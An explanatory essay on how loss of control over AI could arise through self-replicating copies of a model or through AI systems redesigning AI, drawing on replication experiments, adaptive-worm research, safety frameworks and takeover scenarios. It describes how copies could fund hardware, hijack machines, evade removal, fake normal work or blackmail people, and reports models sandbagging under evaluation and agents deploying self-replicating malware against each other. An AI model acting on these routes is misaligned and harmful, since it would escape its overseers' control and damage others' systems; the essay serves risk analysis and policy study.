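# Copying and redesigning: two routes to loss of control over AI

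## What it takes to copy an AI model and what it takes to build a better one

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no practical way to regain it. It could happen in two ways. Running copies of an existing AI model could spread from computer to computer until nobody can find them all and shut them down. Or AI systems could take over the work of developing AI and produce more capable systems faster than people can check them. Copying a model takes a file and suitable hardware, while building a better one takes most of what an AI company has, including researchers, experiments, data and a very large amount of computing.

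### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the other. A training program sets the weights automatically. It shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights, which are kept in an ordinary but very large computer file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

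The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a huge, varied body of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computing and more human labor. Developers train it on sample answers and reward outputs that people rate highly or that a program can verify, such as computer code that passes its tests.

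Using the finished model is called inference. The chips read the weights, combine them with the user's input and compute an output. Inference normally doesn't change the weights, so two machines with the same file run the same model. Performance can still vary, because "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when the operator pays for the computing to produce more steps.

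### Agents, and who holds the weights

A model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. To act in the world, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model's output names an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the task ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent only when it runs in a loop with tools and memory. An agent that can use a command line can copy files, rent servers and start programs. It can also edit training code and launch experiments. Both routes to loss of control therefore involve agents rather than models on their own.

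Developers decide who gets the weights. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the developer can log and filter what they do, change the model or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training, nearly all of them weights) and gives a few lines of code for loading and serving the model.

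Such a release is permanent, because a hosting site can take down its page but cannot delete the copies that people have already made. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The open models are also close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

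Closed weights stay closed only as long as the developer keeps them secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Most developers who release a model's weights keep back the training code and data, so these models are usually not open source in the full sense. Someone who downloads the weights can copy the model exactly without learning how to build the next one.

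### The price of a copy and the price of an improvement

The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, took up 1,560.94 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them in July 2026. At full speed, copying them takes about 21 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and about three and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

Running the copy is harder than moving it because the weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that do the computing. Hyperstack spread them over 32 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 2,560 gigabytes in all, which is enough for the file and about 1,000 gigabytes of working data. The chips rented for $64 an hour. The model was ready for requests eleven minutes after the software started, although the H100 was not on the official list of supported hardware. The chip maker AMD ran the same model on eight of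 its newer MI355X chips.

A service with many customers needs more chips. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) cites Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 for production use. These three companies sell or rent out computing and have some reason to make the job look manageable. Still, the file size and the chips' memory are easy to check, and they determine the minimum number of chips needed.

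Home computers have far too little memory to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026) calculated in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits. It uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at each step, which saves computing, but the rest must stay loaded in case a later step needs them.

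A better model costs far more. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, put the computing for one training run at the frontier at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. For $500 million, one could rent Hyperstack's 32 chips for roughly 890 years. (The two figures belong to different models, so the comparison shows only the scale of the difference.)

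Before the big training run, researchers also have to think of a change to the network, the data or the training method, test it on smaller models, and work out whether it will still help at full size. Many ideas fail, and it can take a long time to find out. Research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on computing.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, so matching an earlier leading model keeps getting cheaper.

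Developers can improve a model without starting from scratch. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes at very low cost. Because the teacher must already be better, distillation cannot directly produce a model that surpasses the best existing ones. A more ambitious approach is to continue training a finished model. According to 问舟, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by putting K3 through large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) in hundreds of fields and replacing some of the network's layers with ones that handle long texts more efficiently. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 percent above the average model, compared with 0.9 percent for K3.

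Copying K3 and improving it differ in how predictable the results are, as well as in price. A person who copies K3 knows what the copy will be able to do, because K3 can already do it. A team that tries to improve K3 may spend heavily and get no improvement, or get a model with abilities nobody predicted.

### Loss of control and how developers test for it

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that deletes a company's database against instructions has malfunctioned, perhaps badly, but this isn't loss of control under their definition if staff can stop the agent and restore a backup. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control,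 in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. AI redesigning AI could involve some of both, since a company might willingly hand over its research.

Misuse differs from loss of control because a person still controls the AI. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to break into a bank, arresting the criminal may well end the misuse. The boundary can blur, because someone could set an AI system loose on purpose, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human control. This becomes loss of control once nobody, including that person, can stop the system.

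Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an active loss of control. The AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and someone must have deployed them where they have the access to do it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

Most of the available evidence is about what models can do, and it comes from tests called capability evaluations. A tester typically puts the model in a scaffold, gives it a task in a sealed-off computer environment, and scores the outcome. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, at least under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better scaffold or more computing power might have changed the result, and because some models can now tell a test from real use. In some experiments, models have scored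 lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. This policy, called a safety framework, is a published document that sets out which abilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Its core is a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the company will guard the weights more closely and monitor how people use the model.

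Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and some of these include thresholds for replication or automated AI research. Several developers applied stronger safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. The frameworks remain largely voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies follow them.

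### The two routes

In the copying route, people lose control because running copies of a model spread while its abilities stay roughly the same. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its servers, and the agent can access its own weights. It copies them to rented machines, starts the model there, and pays the rent with money it earns online. Each new copy does the same. The company notices and shuts down its own servers, but people would still have to find all the other copies, which by then are running in several countries under accounts that nobody has connected to one another.

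In the redesign route, people lose control because AI systems produce more capable AI systems and human understanding falls behind. Suppose a company's agents do most of the work on its next model, including writing the training code, running the experiments and summarizing the results. The new model then does the same job faster. After a few rounds, the staff are approving changes they can no longer follow, and they cannot tell whether the newest model does what they want or only appears to. The model's weights have not left the company, and the staff may still have an off switch, but they no longer know when they should use it or whether it would work. Parts of this process are already ordinary practice. Chen and colleagues cite a report that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, though deciding which problems to work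 on was still a bottleneck.

The idea of redesign is much older than the idea of copying. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chen and colleagues count his argument among the origins of what researchers now call recursive self-improvement. The copying route got its usual name only in 2023, when researchers at the testing organization now known as METR coined "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for an agent's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and adjust to new obstacles.

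## Where copying ends and redesign begins

Whether a case belongs to the copying route, the redesign route or neither depends on three things: whether the new system is the same as the old one, whether it is more capable, and whether anyone with the authority to approve it did so.

### The three questions

Two agents are strictly the same if their weights and their whole scaffolds match. *SIA* (2026), a paper about a system that updates both, counts the agent's standing instructions as part of the scaffold. Weights are easy to compare because a standard program can compute a short fingerprint of each file. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, point out that a replicating model could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site, but the same model ends up running either way.

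An exact copy of an AI system is as capable as the original, given the same hardware and the same time to reason. Someone has to test a redesigned system to find out whether it is more capable, and the answer depends on the test, because a model can get better at programming and worse at translation. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, such as a set of tests or a human rater, that determines what "better" means. For loss of control, the gains that matter most are those that make a system harder to stop or better at building the next one.

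Approval has to come from someone with authority over both the model and the machines it runs on. A criminal who spreads an open-weight model across hacked computers has approved every copy, but had no right to use the computers. Approval also has limits. A person who tells an agent to set up one copy on a rented server hasn't approved the copies that this copy might make.

A case belongs to the copying route if a system about as capable as the original spreads without approval. It belongs to the redesign route if AI systems produce a more capable system and people either did not approve it or could not judge what they were approving. Approved redesigns can still count because people can lose control of the process even if they approve every step.

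Copying and redesigning an AI are both routine when done with informed approval. For example, a company with a popular model runs many copies of it at once, and its software may start more when traffic rises. Zhou and Freeman describe autonomous replication as a model deploying and propagating itself "without human control". If those last three words were removed, the description would come close to ordinary deployment.

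AI systems already take part in approved redesign through product development. According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, with Claude writing most of it. The amount of code is a poor measure of how much better the next model will be, but it does show how much of the work AI can do with management's knowledge and approval.

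### Copies with changes

Compression is the easiest borderline case to classify. Rounding the weights of a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. This changes the stored numbers, so the file's fingerprint no longer matches the original's. But the model has learned nothing new, and rounding tends to make it slightly less accurate. A compressed copy therefore belongs to the copying route, and it may spread more easily than the original because it needs less memory.

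A fine-tuned copy, one that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples, could belong to either route. If a user trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, that is still copying, because the model could already do what was asked. Earlier tests of its behavior no longer apply, however. Moonshot's further training of K3 was redesign, with the company's approval, because it produced a better agent, K3.1 Pro. An agent that spread without permission and trained each new copy on what the last one had learned would begin on the copying route and move to the redesign route once the training made the copies noticeably more capable.

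A developer can make an agent more capable by improving its scaffold, for example by adding a memory, a web browser or a routine for checking its own work, and the fingerprint of the weights will still match. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to test questions may not predict how it will act inside a scaffold, partly because the scaffold gives it far more input, and the input is more complex. The paper presents its evidence as preliminary. If the argument is right, examining only the bare model isn't enough to know how the agent will behave.

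A scaffold that makes an agent more capable is therefore a redesign. Chen and colleagues regard an agent's changes to its own scaffold as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because both people and the agent can read and edit the scaffold. These changes can also accumulate indefinitely, whereas an improved answer is gone when the task ends and an adjustment to the weights during use may last for one session. But this kind of redesign is easier to check, because people can't read a file of weights the way they can read a scaffold. It probably also reaches its limit sooner, since the scaffold has to work with whatever abilities the model has.

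A model can also install a different model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which closed models installed an open one. This case belongs to the copying route because the installed model is the one that spreads, and it would belong there even if the installed model were the stronger of the two. The installer has not replicated itself, because its own weights stayed where they were, and it has not built a successor, because the installed model already existed. Anyone trying to stop the spread mainly needs to know whether the installed model can set up the next copy by itself.

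### Agents that carry no weights

Some agents can spread without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, uses the example of OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and the agent sends its requests over the internet to a model that a company runs.

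*Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of a woman named Alice who tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to create a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its text files and starts the second agent. Even at a generous estimate of one megabyte, the files are about a million times smaller than the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, and they take about a second to upload.

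Alice approved the first copy. If that copy makes others without anyone's permission, the case belongs to the copying route, because the text, the program and the model behind them are unchanged. A reader of the essay objected to the name "personality self-replicator" and preferred "scaffolded system", adding that a set of weights, a character or a single conversation could each count as the "self" that replicates. The author replied that the name was meant to show how little has to move, because the agent can use the same model from anywhere and download most of the scaffold.

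Agents that don't have their model's weights are much easier to control. A company that recognizes the agents' requests can refuse them, which stops every agent that depends on its model. Hosting companies can shut down the servers, and payment companies can cut off the money. The author expected harms like those of computer viruses. In the discussion below the essay, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 at under 20 percent, excluding scams started by people. But agents can switch to another company's model. Once they can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, refusing their requests no longer works, and the case becomes ordinary self-replication.

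These agents can also drift toward redesign. Another reader expected that many would look for changes that would help them operate better and then deploy a changed copy. The model limits how far this can go, but that limit can change. If the company replaces its model with a better one, a redesign it has approved for its customers, every agent that uses the model may become more capable at once, including the unapproved ones, without a change to any of its files.

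### Quantity and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways an intellect could far exceed a human one, summarized for a reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

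Copying an AI adds more minds of the same kind, while redesigning it can produce a better kind. An AI can become faster with or without redesign, since an unchanged model runs faster on faster chips and researchers can also design a model that needs less computing. Bostrom treated the ability to copy software and the ability to edit it as separate advantages over biological brains, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. He called a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and expected it to avoid the disagreements that slow down human organizations. But identical weights don't guarantee a common goal, since two copies of the same present-day model can work against each other if their instructions conflict.

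More minds also help less with some tasks than with others. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, and they would have to spend time communicating. If a model fails at a problem by bad luck, more copies mean more attempts, but if it lacks an idea the problem requires, all the copies may fail in the same way. The definition in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires the group as a whole to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many general fields, so a large number of copies is not enough by itself.

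The copying route doesn't require the copies to be smarter together than one alone, because each extra copy is one more that people have to find. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually produce the other two. Copies that work as AI researchers would be one way to get from many copies to a smarter system.

### One rule for both routes

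The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that grew out of a conference in California, puts copying and redesign under a single rule. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity". The phrase "quality or quantity" closely matches Bostrom's distinction, although the principle's heading mentions only recursive self-improvement.

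Principle 22 permits both copying and redesign under strict conditions, but the word "designed" is a weakness because, read literally, it excludes systems that can replicate without having been designed to. A general-purpose model, for example, may be able to copy itself because it is good at programming and running servers. AI research fits the wording better, because companies deliberately build and use models for it.

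The second statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its first red line is that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

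This wording closes the gap in Principle 22 because it applies regardless of what the system was designed to do. It is also much stricter, since a system can cross the line just by having the ability. Air and colleagues have since demonstrated self-replication by open-weight models in tests, so on a literal reading some models have already crossed it. But an agent that installs a clearly weaker model on a stranger's server would not cross the line by doing so, because the new system is neither an exact copy nor similar in ability.

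When one rule covers both copying and redesign, nobody has to settle whether a compressed or fine-tuned model is a copy or a successor before deciding that it needed approval. A short rule is also easier for countries to agree on. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the Beijing proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

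The joint rule treats approval as equally effective for copying and redesign. Explicit approval resolves most of the concern about copying, but a person approving a redesign may have only a summary written by an AI system and may not understand the change. The Beijing statement has a separate red line against AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability to copy or redesign themselves. That would cover a false summary, but not an accurate one that nobody can understand.

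Self-replication and self-improvement also call for different evidence. A later IDAIS statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to their governments that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. A tester can check for self-replication by seeing whether a working copy is running on another machine. Self-improvement has no such endpoint, since even a coding assistant that fixes an error in a training program contributes a little. The Beijing scientists also wanted governments to register large training runs. Registration could reveal an expensive redesign but would miss copying, which involves no training run. The joint wording works as a statement of principle, but enforcing it would require a separate test for each half.

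### Degrees of redesign

A test for the "improve" half would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. Chen and colleagues use a three-level scale. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal, such as a test score, determines which changes look better, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

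For example, an agent might edit the code for training a model. At the first level, an engineer reads every edit before it takes effect. At the second, the agent tries hundreds of edits overnight and keeps those that improve the score, and the engineer examines the best version in the morning. At the third, the best version is used to train the next agent without an engineer examining it first, and that agent starts the next round.

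Nearly all the papers in the survey belong to the second level. This is weak evidence about the most advanced companies, because outsiders see only what those companies publish. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark presents the third level as a future possibility, predicting that each version of Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement".

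What the loop can change also matters. If the evaluator is fixed and the system cannot change it, the system can improve only by that standard, and people can check the results against it. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement. If the system can also rewrite the evaluator, its scores may rise because it has improved or because it has made the test easier. The survey found few closed loops of any kind and describes those that rewrite their own evaluators as the most consequential.

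The first level clearly satisfies the Beijing requirement of explicit human approval, and the third clearly does not. At the second, people approve the finished system but not each change, and the red line doesn't specify whether that is enough. A company can move gradually from the first level to the third, saving staff some time at each step, whereas an unapproved copy starts running on a particular machine at a particular moment.

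## How the spread of copies could end human control

The argument that copies of an AI model could end human control has five premises: the model's weights get outside anyone's control, the model obtains hardware, it keeps itself running, it spreads faster than people remove it, and the resulting population either does serious harm or becomes so large and scattered that nobody can recall it. All five must hold for the argument to work, and some are much easier to defend than others.

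### Getting out

A model's weights can leave its developer's control through open release, theft or self-exfiltration, in which the model moves its own weights off the developer's machines. Anyone can already download models that are only a few months behind the best. But a model runs only when somebody starts it, and that person can usually stop it, so the spread of weights does not by itself end human control.

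For an open-weight model, then, the premise depends on whether someone would release a self-copying agent. The history of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without human help, suggests that some people would. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, and that these infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. The report is about people who use AI to build worms, not about AI systems acting on their own, but the kind of person who launches a worm might well release a self-copying agent too.

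With a closed model, someone could steal the weights, or the model could copy them out itself. It's less obvious why a model would do this. Air and colleagues argue that developers are training models for longer and more independent tasks, and that an agent with a long task does better if it stays running, controls more resources and avoids shutdown. In *AI Replication*, the security specialist Chris Rohlf (2024), who is skeptical of the whole scenario, suggests that an agent might simply copy its work to other machines as insurance against hardware and software failures. Conflicting orders can also lead to self-replication. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had conflicting orders for rewriting a shared program and used self-replicating malware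 against one another.

That does not show that models tend to escape. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, and they say that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. An escaped frontier model would also need more hardware than a small open one, although it might get around this by training a smaller model on its own outputs or by installing an open model. For now, the spread of copies seems more likely to start with a person deliberately releasing an open-weight model.

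### Renting hardware

Rohlf considers three ways for an agent to get computing power: honest work, cybercrime, and breaking into other people's machines. Honest work includes freelance writing, programming, online surveys and bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. One bounty can pay tens of thousands of dollars. An agent can work around the clock, so jobs that pay too little for a person to live on might still cover its costs. It could keep the money in cryptocurrency without opening a bank account.

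A copy that rents its hardware must earn more than its hosting costs, and the surplus determines how quickly it can multiply. Suppose that hosting costs $20 an hour, the copy earns $30 an hour, and starting another copy takes $14,400, which is 30 days of hosting paid in advance. The surplus is $10 an hour, or $240 a day:

$14,400 ÷ $240 per day = 60 days

If each new copy saves up in the same way, the population doubles every 60 days. One copy becomes 64 in about a year and roughly a million in three years and three months.

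The numbers are assumptions, but $20 is within the range of real prices. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for the models in their experiments costs $1 to $8 an hour, and Hyperstack's chips for Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour. The size of the model has little effect on the doubling time. If a new copy costs a month's hosting, copies that earn one and a half times what they spend will double in number in 60 days.

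That margin would be hard to maintain. If earnings fall from $30 to $25, the doubling time rises to 120 days. At $20 the copy can cover its costs but can't multiply, and below $20 it runs out of money. Earnings would probably fall, because anyone else can run the same open-weight model and sell the same work legally. Competition should push the price of that work down toward the cost of running the model, and a copy without a legal identity has no obvious way to charge more.

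Crime could restore the margin. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and charge for unlocking them. Rohlf puts the average payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would pay for about 347 new copies in the example. Such crimes attract police and security researchers, who might find the copies and shut them down. But as Rohlf points out, the threat of arrest is unlikely to deter an AI agent the way it deters some people.

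### Stealing hardware

Copies on hijacked machines pay no rent, so their growth depends on how quickly they can break into more machines. If the population doubled every three days, 1,000 hijacked machines would become 1,024,000 in thirty days. Over the same period, the population of rented copies in the earlier example would grow by about 41 percent.

Growth on stolen machines slows as the vulnerable ones run out, because a growing share of attacks hit machines that already run a copy. Suppose there are 2 million vulnerable machines, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share already taken. The population then reaches one million after about 33 days, instead of the 30 it would take at a constant growth rate, and 1.8 million after about 42 days. After that it can add at most 200,000 more machines, however good the copies are at breaking in.

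Copying time alone doesn't make three days unrealistic. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for each new copy in their experiments, and at one doubling an hour, a single copy would become a million in 20 hours. But their agent needed a server with suitable graphics chips, and the experimenters told it where to find one. Few servers on the open internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding some that are both reachable and poorly defended.

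Zhou and Freeman describe a way around that shortage. They think small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, with a doubling time of days. These devices are numerous, and their owners rarely check what is running on them. But only small models fit on them, and small models are weaker, so a replicator can run in more places only if its copies are less capable. This trade-off becomes less severe as small models improve.

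### Ordinary worms and adaptive ones

Rohlf's main objection comes from the history of worms. In the early days of the internet, a worm could reach a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours. Such outbreaks became much rarer in the 2010s, and Rohlf gives several reasons. Spies and criminals found better uses for a good security flaw than spreading a conspicuous worm. Operating systems gained protections that made flaws harder to exploit, and companies installed security updates sooner. Defenders learned to detect outbreaks and work together to stop them. The machines on the internet also became less alike, so a single flaw affected fewer of them.

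An AI agent that tried to spread would face the same obstacles. Rohlf argued that it would also struggle to find new flaws in its targets, because that usually requires studying a program closely, and an attacker can see very little of how a distant server works. That is why human attackers often prefer to trick an employee into giving them access. Rohlf was more concerned that an agent might break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it runs in, because it can inspect that environment directly. He judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model at the time could exploit flaws well enough.

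The 2026 replication experiments show that models have since become much better at exploiting flaws. Rohlf's points about the targets have held up better, and understanding how an ordinary worm works helps show how far they apply to an AI replicator.

An ordinary worm can use only the attacks its author built into it. WannaCry, which locked the files of hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, relied on an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Machines were safe from that attack if they had installed a security update that had been available for months. WannaCry also contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti regard attacks of this quality, which work on widely used software without any action by the user, as the main bottleneck to building a worm on that scale.

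An adaptive worm devises its attacks as it spreads. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The worm's AI agent examines a machine, guesses its weak point, writes an attack, and revises the attack if it fails. The weak point may be a default password on one machine and a badly configured website on the next. If a security update blocks one way in, the agent can look for another. It can also read public warnings about newly discovered flaws and exploit those flaws on machines that haven't yet been updated.

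This weakens two of Rohlf's points. Variety among machines protects them less if the attacker can adjust to each one. And an agent doesn't need to discover unknown flaws in software on remote machines, because, as Guan and colleagues note, most real attacks use known flaws, missing updates and configuration mistakes. But an agent without a WannaCry-class attack can spread only to machines with a weakness it can exploit. Nobody knows how many such machines exist, or how many of them could run a model.

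Adaptive worms also need hardware that can run their AI model. In the design by Guan and colleagues, the worm installs the model on any captured machine with a suitable graphics chip, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to it. This means the worm doesn't depend on a company's servers, but it also makes the worm slow and conspicuous. Each target takes hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm needed about five days to capture half of a test network of 33 machines. A classic worm might have needed minutes or hours.

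The number of captured machines at first rose roughly in a straight line, not by repeated doubling, and then leveled off as only the harder targets remained. The worm spread this way even in favorable conditions, where every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. However, a network of 33 machines is too small to predict from it how a worm would grow across the internet. No experiment has yet confirmed at scale the three-day doubling time assumed in the example above.

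### Staying ahead of removal

To stop a population of copies from growing, people must remove half of it in every doubling period. If copies on rented machines doubled every 60 days, hosting companies would have two months to find half of them. Defenders would have only three days if copies on stolen machines doubled that quickly. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, and by then one copy on a stolen machine would have become about ten.

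Test environments may make removal look harder than it is. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared those used by Air and colleagues to "soft jelly" and thought that even medium monitoring at a real company would make the results far less alarming. A spreading model leaves traces, such as very large file transfers, busy graphics chips and network scans, but large transfers and busy chips are routine at a company that works with AI.

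The copies have no central machine whose removal would stop them all. Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher on the Air team, told *The Guardian* that a rogue AI could soon be impossible to stop because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a more moderate conclusion about the worm that Guan and colleagues built. It could outlive the machine that launched it, but defenders can still cut off its paths by isolating infected machines, dividing up networks, canceling stolen passwords and fixing flaws.

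O'Reilly and Ladish may both be right, but about different machines. A company with a security team can probably clear its own network. The copies that last would be on machines that nobody monitors, and a few are enough to restart the spread. If people removed 99 percent of a million copies, the remaining 10,000 could grow back to a million in 20 days at the assumed rate, unless someone had also fixed the security holes that let them in.

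Defenders will also have AI, which Rohlf expects to help them a good deal and attackers only marginally, since an agent that can find a flaw can also help to fix it. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), pictures the future internet as an ecology in which some self-replicating agents live off other people's machines and people release defensive agents against them, like white blood cells. The replicators never quite disappear in this picture, but they don't take over either. Much depends on the neglected devices, because a fix protects a machine only after someone installs it.

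### Strength in numbers

If the copies spread and people fail to remove them, they might still be only an expensive nuisance. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion. Even a disaster on that scale wouldn't necessarily be a loss of control, since people could rebuild their systems.

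Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had imagined an AI that outwits humanity because it is vastly more intelligent. Karnofsky compared the AI systems to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

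Karnofsky based his estimate of their number on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He adapted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations to train, and needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. At that rate, 10³⁰ calculations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same machines.

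At present prices, the number is much smaller. The cost of a recent frontier training run would keep only about 890 installations of Kimi K3 running for a year. Each installation can run many agents at once, but not nearly enough to reach Karnofsky's figure. His figure depends on a far larger training run and very cheap operation afterward, so it describes a possible future and not the situation in 2026.

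Karnofsky thought that a large population of AI systems could find a way around people unplugging their servers, though he agreed that this would make things harder for them. The systems might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, so that everything officially belonged to humans. Or they might stay on a company's own machines and fake signs of normal work. A modest amount of protected hardware could then serve as a headquarters for making money, recruiting more allies and developing weapons.

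Karnofsky also considered whether rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, would keep one another in check. He answered that this doesn't help if the AI systems share goals and cooperate against people. But he assumed that they would cooperate in order to ask what would follow, and that assumption is disputed. Without it, several hundred million copies are separate workers, and people could use many of them to catch the others.

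In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run most of the copies on purpose because doing so is profitable. The systems need to escape only when they turn against people. Rohlf's critique has less force here because he asks how an agent could get computing power against the will of the computers' owners, and in this scenario the owners provide it.

The two do meet in Karnofsky's other scenario, in which people limit human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers. A single system hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits human allies, and earns money to rent more servers. To the authorities, this might look like an investment firm renting servers. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares the unused computing power in such a world to dry tinder waiting for a spark. All of Rohlf's obstacles apply here, and so does the rental arithmetic.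 But a copy with the skills of a well-paid programmer or trader could earn far more than $30 an hour. At $100 an hour and the same costs, the doubling time falls from 60 days to about a week.

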